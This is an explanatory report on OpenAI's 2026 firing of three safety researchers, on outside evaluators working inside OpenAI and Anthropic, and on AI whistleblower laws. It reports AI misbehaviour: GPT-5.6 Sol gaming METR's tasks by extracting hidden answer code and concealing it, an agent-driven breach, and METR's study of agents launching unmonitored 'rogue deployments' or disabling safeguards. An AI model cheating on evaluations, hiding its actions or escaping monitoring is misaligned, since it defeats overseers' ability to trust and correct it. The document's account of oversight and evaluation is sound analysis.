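2. Security investigators called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others. According to Balesni, they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.
3. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.
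4. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and dismissed them.

Korbak wrote on X that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The Indian Express reproduced the post in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Signal is an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages from both people's phones after a set time. OpenAI's investigators could see that the researchers had talked to Greenblatt, but because of this setting they could not read everything the researchers had written. Someone leaking secrets would use the setting, but so would someone worried about a stolen phone. Korbak called it a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If most of his colleagues used it too, finding it on his phone was very weak evidence of a leak. But he also couldn't use the deleted messages to clear himself.

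OpenAI's suspicion would be right only if an employee gave Greenblatt confidential information and he passed it to a journalist. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information and said he never shares such information with reporters. The researchers deny giving him any, and also deny going to The Information themselves.

The three researchers argued that they had no motive to talk to reporters, because the article undermined their attempt to negotiate limits between companies. This is plausible, since rivals are unlikely to negotiate through people they suspect of talking to the press. But someone with the same worries might have thought that publicity would force OpenAI to change course. OpenAI has not publicly identified the article's source.

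### What each side says

| | What OpenAI says | What the researcher says | What both accept | What no outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He broke clear policies on sensitive information. Signal was not an approved channel. | OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He shared no secrets. | He worked with METR for OpenAI and used Signal. | What the deleted messages contained |
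| Balesni | The same as for Korbak | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He had permission and removed the secrets. | He exchanged Signal messages with Greenblatt. | What the permission covered, and whether the draft still contained secrets |
| Wang | She broke policies on sensitive information. Her access to the inbox was not itself the problem. | OpenAI told her the reason was that she accessed an executive's email. She opened a sensitive message by mistake. | She had access to the inbox. | How many messages she opened, and what she did with them |

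OpenAI has accused the three mostly as a group. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune about a "pattern of misconduct" but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. Korbak says he was told of that link in his exit meeting. OpenAI could have confirmed or denied his account without revealing any secret.

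OpenAI published a longer statement on 9 October, unsigned and attributed to its research leaders. According to the text in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI also said it generally keeps employment matters private. Large employers commonly do this, often on legal advice, so its silence about the details doesn't show that it has none.

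*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, suggests that an earlier case may also have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, and nobody outside the company knew what information was involved, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI had told him exactly which action he was fired for, and his account embarrassed the company.

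### Wang and the executive's email

In a post quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Wang wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She did not say that OpenAI had mentioned METR or Greenblatt to her. The company had given her access to the email for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal, but IT never did, and she couldn't remove it herself. The mail app on her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. She says she didn't share what the message contained.

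The Journal reported that OpenAI told her she was dismissed for *repeatedly* accessing the inbox, whereas her explanation concerns a single sensitive message. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a merged inbox could easily cause many accidental openings. OpenAI's mail logs should show whether the openings were accidental, since accidental ones would be scattered among her own messages, while opening a series of emails on one subject would look deliberate. The IT department's records should also show when she first asked to have the access removed. A neutral reviewer could probably resolve her case faster than Korbak's or Balesni's, because the evidence wasn't set to disappear.

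An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company didn't have a problem with the access itself. It may have objected to what Wang did with something she read, or to something else. In their letter, the three researchers mention a rumour at the company about "a shared board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They don't connect the rumour to any one of the three, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

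If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI punished her very harshly for a mistake its IT department helped cause, although its leaders promised on 9 October to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. If she read the executive's email on purpose, many employers would have dismissed her. Common Dreams reported in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* that when the news broke, Representative Greg Casar said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers". Of the three cases, that description fits Wang's least well, because even by her own account OpenAI's stated reason had nothing to do with a warning or an evaluator.

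### Trade secrets and contact with evaluators

OpenAI has a good reason to protect its model designs from rivals. During the Hugging Face investigation, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. Anthropic has a similar restriction. It announced in October that METR's staff would get "employee-like access", but it excluded model architectures from what its employees should share with them, because of the risk of leaks.

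The company also needs a record of what its staff tell outsiders. Korbak had a way to keep one, because he and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack as well as on Signal. He hasn't explained publicly why they needed both. If OpenAI later suspected a leak, it could read the Slack messages but had to rely on his account of any Signal messages that had disappeared.

But staff can't help an evaluator much if they have to guess what they are allowed to say. Suppose an evaluator asks an engineer why one agent's log stops at noon on 9 July. The log stops because a new training system saves its logs somewhere else, but nobody has told the engineer whether that system is secret. If the engineer could be fired for guessing wrong, the safest reply is to refer the evaluator to someone else. The evaluator may then not get the answer until after the report is published, if at all.

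Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. OpenAI called its policies clear. Both could be right, because a general ban on sharing trade secrets can be clear even if nobody has decided whether a particular training detail counts as one. OpenAI could publish the policies that applied in August to show how clear they were, without discussing anyone's conduct.

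Better rules would list the topics staff may not discuss and the channels they may use. They would also name someone to answer questions about unclear cases the same day, and protect an employee who asked first and followed the answer. Under such rules, Korbak could have known in advance whether he was allowed to use Signal, and OpenAI would have a much stronger case against anyone who used it when the rules prohibited it.

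Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He didn't name the colleagues, he has an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. His claim is still plausible, because an employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job would have reason to be careful. thezvi noted that current staff had not commented, though they may have kept quiet because they agreed with the company or because it had asked them to. METR and other evaluators could test the claim by comparing how many OpenAI employees contacted them directly before and after October.

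### Whether OpenAI punished them for their views

Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. All three had spoken out publicly. Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. Wang had written that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak had said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does".

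Opinions like these can't be the whole explanation for the dismissals. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and the company didn't dismiss hundreds of people. Pachocki publicly expressed the same worry about monitoring. Korbak had added to his complaint that he was "very happy" OpenAI allowed him to make it.

However, Korbak and Balesni also pushed for specific changes. Korbak argued inside the company that METR needed more access, and Balesni promoted an agreement that could have stopped OpenAI from using a profitable design. Managers could have held this against them even if the leak inquiry was genuine, for example by dismissing a critic for a breach for which someone else would have received a warning. To find out, a reviewer would have to compare their cases with how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal to talk to outsiders.

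Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argue that OpenAI's record gives the public little reason to take its word. They note that it kept at least one earlier incident with its agents quiet for weeks, and that it promised evaluators more access in September, then reportedly dismissed people over information allegedly shared with an evaluator. They write as advocates for whistleblowers, and their examples are a fair reason to distrust OpenAI's assurances, but the examples don't rule out that the people it dismissed broke its rules.

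As Understanding AI suggests, OpenAI's denial of retaliation carries little weight, because the company would deny it whether or not it had retaliated. The same is true of the researchers' account, because they would have a motive to call their dismissal a pretext even if they had broken a serious rule. But their account is easier to disprove, since they describe particular conversations and requests, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to him with any specific concern. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted their claim that it put nothing in writing. Korbak and Balesni probably used a channel the company hadn't approved, but nothing public shows that they passed on a secret.

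### The researchers' letter

The three published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety. They did not ask for their jobs back, and made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR.
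2. It should keep its most capable models monitorable, and should not go ahead with developments that make monitoring harder while it relies on monitoring for safety.
3. It should support open discussion between its safety staff and outside experts, and say clearly how employees may work with them.

OpenAI received the letter before the public saw it. In a memo to staff on 7 October, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. thezvi objected that OpenAI would say this whether or not it meant it.

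In its public statement of 9 October, OpenAI committed to less than the researchers had asked for. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which addressed much of the first recommendation. On the second, it agreed that preserving monitorability required "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", but it did not promise to avoid designs that reduce monitorability before the rest of the industry agreed to do the same. It did not answer the request for clear rules on working with outsiders, and said only that many of its researchers already worked with them productively.

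### The questions from Congress

In their letter of 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats also put 11 sets of questions to Altman, due for answer by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

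The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. Everyone agrees that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders, but this wording leaves out the main dispute, which is whether they passed on anything confidential. The lawmakers' questions are better, because a precise answer to "what did they share?" would give the researchers something definite to confirm or contradict.

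No answer from OpenAI appears to have become public by late November. The company may have replied privately, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) posted OpenAI's previous reply within days, so it would probably have posted a new one too. The lawmakers are in the minority party and can't easily force OpenAI to respond.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company resisted his subpoenas, providing little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The case is about the attacks, but it might eventually produce internal records of how managers treated people who raised concerns.

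On 16 November OpenAI signed the promised agreements with outside assessors. At least one of them, with Apollo Research, sets clearer rules for contact with staff. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. thezvi reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

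An approved employee now has a much better idea of whether a conversation is allowed, which is part of what the three asked for. But under these terms, an employee who isn't on the list can't warn Apollo about a manager in confidence, because the assessors would have to tell OpenAI before discussing it properly. All three researchers have criticised the new arrangements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni said that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they needed to negotiate at all.

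## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2023, METR tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from outside, under a non-disclosure agreement. By November 2026, six of its employees had desks and company laptops at Anthropic, and it had signed a narrower agreement to work inside OpenAI. Evaluators gained much more access in those years, but not always more freedom to publish.

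### Tests of a finished model

Evaluators began by testing models through a software interface shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it had outside groups assess, among other things, whether the model would deceive its overseers and how well it could carry out cyberattacks. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code doesn't define the term, which leaves developers a lot of room to decide.

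METR had fairly good access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it faced strict limits on publication. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's safety claims. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

METR disclosed OpenAI's review at the top of the post and explained it in a footnote. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR said the review had not changed any conclusion. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal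 oversight or accountability". If OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, readers might never have found out.

The results also showed how little evaluators can establish by testing a model from outside. METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

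METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed Sol's cheating and concealment and reported incidents to it. A company that catches such behaviour might also catch something worse. But if a later model misbehaves less, it may only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a test before release cannot rule this out, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do so. This need for access is probably the best technical argument for placing evaluators inside the company.

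### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An evaluator can also review the company's argument that its models are safe enough. These reviews became more important at Anthropic in February 2026, when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic promised to hold back a model it found too risky until it had sufficient protections in place, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports and dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

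There is a serious case for the change, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the change also made Anthropic harder to hold to account. Before, an outsider who knew that the safeguards were missing and development had continued could say the company had broken its pledge. With a risk report, outsiders have to judge an argument instead, which takes expertise and access to the evidence.

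Before the new policy, METR had already reviewed one such argument, Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR agreed with the conclusion. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

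METR and Anthropic disagreed in May, when METR found that Anthropic's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had good access for this review. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version, as well as a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

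METR published two versions of the review. The first criticised the report as it stood, and the second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. An appendix explained the differences, and METR promised another update if Anthropic's final wording materially affected its opinions. Publishing both versions let readers see the changes and also the original objection, which they might have missed if METR had published only the second.

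A review of this kind still depends on which subjects the company chooses to cover in its report. METR's May review covered one section of the report. For Anthropic's next report, from August, METR (2026) lists two reviews, which covered misalignment and automated research. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic left a risk out of its report, reviewers would have no section on it to examine.

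### The Frontier Risk Report

METR designed the assessment itself for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The exercise had four steps:

1. Between 16 February and 16 March, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them.
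2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. This was a notice, not a request for approval, though METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not make one that would withstand a serious effort to stop it. METR expected this to change quickly as models improved.

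Companies controlled some of the evidence in the Frontier Risk Report but had no right to approve its text. Suppose a company's private log showed that an agent tried to disable a safeguard. The company could have kept that log out of the report, but it could not have stopped METR from concluding that the risk was high. Under the terms of the Sol evaluation, OpenAI could also have blocked that conclusion if it depended on the log.

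OpenAI accepted METR's editorial independence in the joint report but kept a right of approval over the Sol post, which came out later, on 26 June. An evaluator's freedom in one report therefore does not reliably predict its freedom in another.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. That probably made it easier for competitors to take part, but the report was little help to a customer or regulator who wanted to know which company was most careful.

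### The first evaluators inside

The first METR employee to work inside Anthropic spent three weeks testing some of the company's monitoring and security systems. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration separately from the joint report. METR published a summary on 26 March.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. They could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical employees. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

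OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. These terms were worse for readers than the joint report's, even though the researchers had seen more. In the same weeks, OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators publicly describe the limits of their work. The monitoring exercise may have improved OpenAI's security a lot, since its engineers could use all 61 pages, but it gave outsiders much less reason to trust the company.

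### The promises of September

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing outside evaluators into the company and giving them the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised to match the commitment and spoke of "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures without specifying how evaluators should work. Evaluators published their minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers. The conditions include control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

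The companies then had to turn the promises into contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies worried that evaluators might take ideas to a rival. One proposal would have had company employees observe evaluators at work, and another would have barred evaluators from working at two developers at once. The concern is reasonable, because a researcher who learns about a new training method can't forget it when the contract ends. But an employee who observes an evaluator also learns what the evaluator is asking, and colleagues may be less candid in front of an observer.

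One of those people said that by 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to be softening. If the date is right, the change began before Reuters published its story the following week, so publicity from the story can't fully explain it.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the risks of misaligned AI.

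METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic says it cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is a clear improvement on the summer exercise at OpenAI, because a developer can't as easily use redactions to hide embarrassing information if the evaluator can say they look unjustified.

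The ban on discussing architectures is the most important restriction. A model's design can affect how much of its reasoning it writes down, which was the subject of the dispute over OpenAI's Astra. METR can partly get around the ban by giving a model hard problems and measuring how many it solves without written reasoning. This test would show the effect of a design METR isn't allowed to see, but it might not provide any warning about a design Anthropic is only planning.

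Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving the group more access and publication rights after the current review.

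A trial period makes sense for an unfamiliar organisation that will handle sensitive information. But Anthropic decides which evaluators get broader access, and it will decide after reading SecureBio's review. An evaluator that wants that access therefore has a reason to please the company in its first report, which is also the one Anthropic can stop it from publishing. Anthropic could remove much of this incentive by publishing the conditions for broader access and letting someone else judge whether an evaluator has met them.

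Anthropic also expects evaluators to be independent of the developer they assess, so they cannot own its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR already takes no money from AI companies. It is less clear how the rule applies to Faculty, an Accenture-owned commercial firm that Anthropic also wants as an evaluator.

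### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said they would have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each group's access depends on its task:

- **Apollo** has a team of six for four months. It will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
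- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

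OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi reports that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. A second METR project, on monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, even when that information supports a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public has no other way to examine those models.

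Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Both restrictions matter because evaluators can request only the records they know about. An evaluator who reads in a chat that a test "failed again" can ask about the earlier failures. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

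The larger difference is that Anthropic's agreement lets METR assess the company's practices and incidents. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even with perfect access to a training run, METR could not use its OpenAI assignment to find out whether executives had overruled a warning about the run. OpenAI's pilot is useful technical work, but it falls well short of what Altman promised.

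The table compares METR's main arrangements in 2026.

| Arrangement | Who chose the questions | What evaluators could see | Who approved the text | What the company could redact | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR used its own tests | The finished model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff | Confidential information, and by law any risk conclusion that relied on it | METR; OpenAI gave free access |
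| Review of Anthropic's February risk report, May | Anthropic wrote the report; METR reviewed one section | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to questions | Terms not reported | Parts of its own report, which METR had read | METR |
| Frontier Risk Report, May | METR | Leading internal models, their raw reasoning and company information | METR | Its own non-public information | METR; companies gave free access |
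| Exercise inside OpenAI, July to August | The exercise covered only OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documentation and some staff, under escort | The evaluators agreed to publish only a summary | Sensitive information, which evaluators could not disclose | METR took no payment; Redwood's terms not reported |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | METR, on risks, incidents and practices | Roughly what risk assessment staff see, except customer data, privileged information and architectures | METR | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | METR; Anthropic provides offices and equipment |
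| METR inside OpenAI, from November | OpenAI and METR agreed on one training run | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | Confidential information | METR |

### If the company withdraws access

A developer can stop cooperating with any of these evaluators, and that possibility can influence them even if the developer never threatens to do so. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR admitted that its need for good relationships affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report, and that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions.

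Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work quite well, but a bank can't remove an examiner because it dislikes a report. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and the White House accord doesn't create a regulator that could require Anthropic to let METR back in.

Evaluators can help readers allow for these limits by publishing them, as METR did in its note on Sol. This works well for a fixed restriction. A reader who knows that METR can't see Anthropic's architectures won't take METR's report as reassurance about them.

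Outside evaluation works much less well when evaluators soften critical conclusions to protect a relationship. Readers who know this sometimes happens can't tell which conclusions were softened, or how many, if any. They can only trust every favourable passage a little less, which is unfair to a company that put no pressure on anyone.

The Frontier Risk Report let companies withdraw silently before they approved any disclosures. Readers can't allow for a withdrawal they don't know about. If ten companies joined a similar exercise, three had serious problems, and two of those three withdrew, the published report would show problems at one company in eight (12.5 percent) rather than three in ten (30 percent). If the evaluator had named all ten at the start, readers would at least know that two had left.

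Anthropic's October announcement made it much harder for the company to remove METR's six employees quietly, because reporters would notice. The company could more easily take longer to answer their questions or move a project to a system they can't open. METR's proposal of 14 October would help with this, since it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to disclose limits on access.

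Published terms can also change. Obsolete reported in 2025 that, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had dropped an early promise about how it would define its next level of safeguards. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but its main list of revisions did not mention it, so few readers would have found it. An evaluator with a public agreement is better placed to notice a change in its own terms, but it can alert the public only if it is free to announce the change.

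METR's experience with Anthropic is some evidence against the objection. METR publicly criticised the company's risk report in May and received its broadest access in October. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after a summer of alarming incidents, and excluding its best-known critic would have looked terrible. The harder test will come when an evaluator's finding could delay an important model.

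Companies could make access more secure by agreeing to a minimum term and a notice period, and by letting an evaluator publish a statement if it leaves early. Press accounts of the Anthropic agreement mention none of these protections. OpenAI's short contracts create a different problem. The company can drop a critic by not offering another contract after a six-week project, and to outsiders that would look like a project that ended on time.

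## Laws that protect staff who disclose risks

California law had protected some AI safety staff for nine months when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It protects staff for reporting certain dangers to a manager or a public authority, but not for talking to a journalist, an outside researcher or the public, which is how outsiders learned about many of the disputes since 2023.

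### Who can report what in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the most protection to "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to judge or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees have protection only for reporting violations of law, including violations of SB 53 itself.

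It isn't clear how many people California's SB 53 protects. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The law doesn't protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Before lawmakers passed the bill, they removed contractors from it and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

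A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

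1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
3. escape the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude many risks. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, whatever its scale. No person directed the Hugging Face breach, but it apparently did far less than $1 billion of damage. An employee who warned about similar agents would have to argue that the next attack could be much worse.

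Employees may find it easier to report that a developer has broken its own promise. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so any employee can report a failure to comply. If the framework states that staff monitor every test of an agent, an engineer who sees an unmonitored test has a clear violation to report. If it requires only "appropriate" monitoring, she has to argue about what is appropriate. A company that writes a vague framework therefore weakens its staff's protection.

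Covered employees can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. California's general whistleblower statute also allows employees to report violations of law to any government or law enforcement agency.

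Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the person who made a report on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had no guarantee that the board would see their warning.

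SB 53's reporting channel has two weaknesses. The law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who sent a report, which may be easy if only a few people knew about the problem. An employee can also use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. If she honestly reported a danger on thin evidence, and the company identified and dismissed her, she might have no claim under SB 53.

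An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's actions would frighten other staff into silence. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, so the lawsuit is the greater risk to a company.

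These rules would help when an employee and her company dispute why she was dismissed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Under SB 53, an employee doesn't have to prove the company's motive by herself. But she must first have made a protected report, and concerns about child safety would rarely fit the definition of a catastrophic risk.

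SB 53 also requires companies to disclose some information whether or not an employee speaks up. A large developer must publish its safety framework and review it every year. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must describe and justify any redactions as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic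 risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation of SB 53.

### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Union protects more kinds of people. Since August 2026, Article 87 of its AI Act has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger to the public is imminent.

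A report has to concern a breach of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting a serious danger may be a breach. The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but if she is fired, she probably can't rely on European employment protection to get her job back.

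New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates developers but doesn't appear to include staff protections like California's. Workers there would rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI describes that law as broader than California's general statute, because it covers contractors and dangers that aren't illegal. It can also apply to significant harm to a single person. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California.

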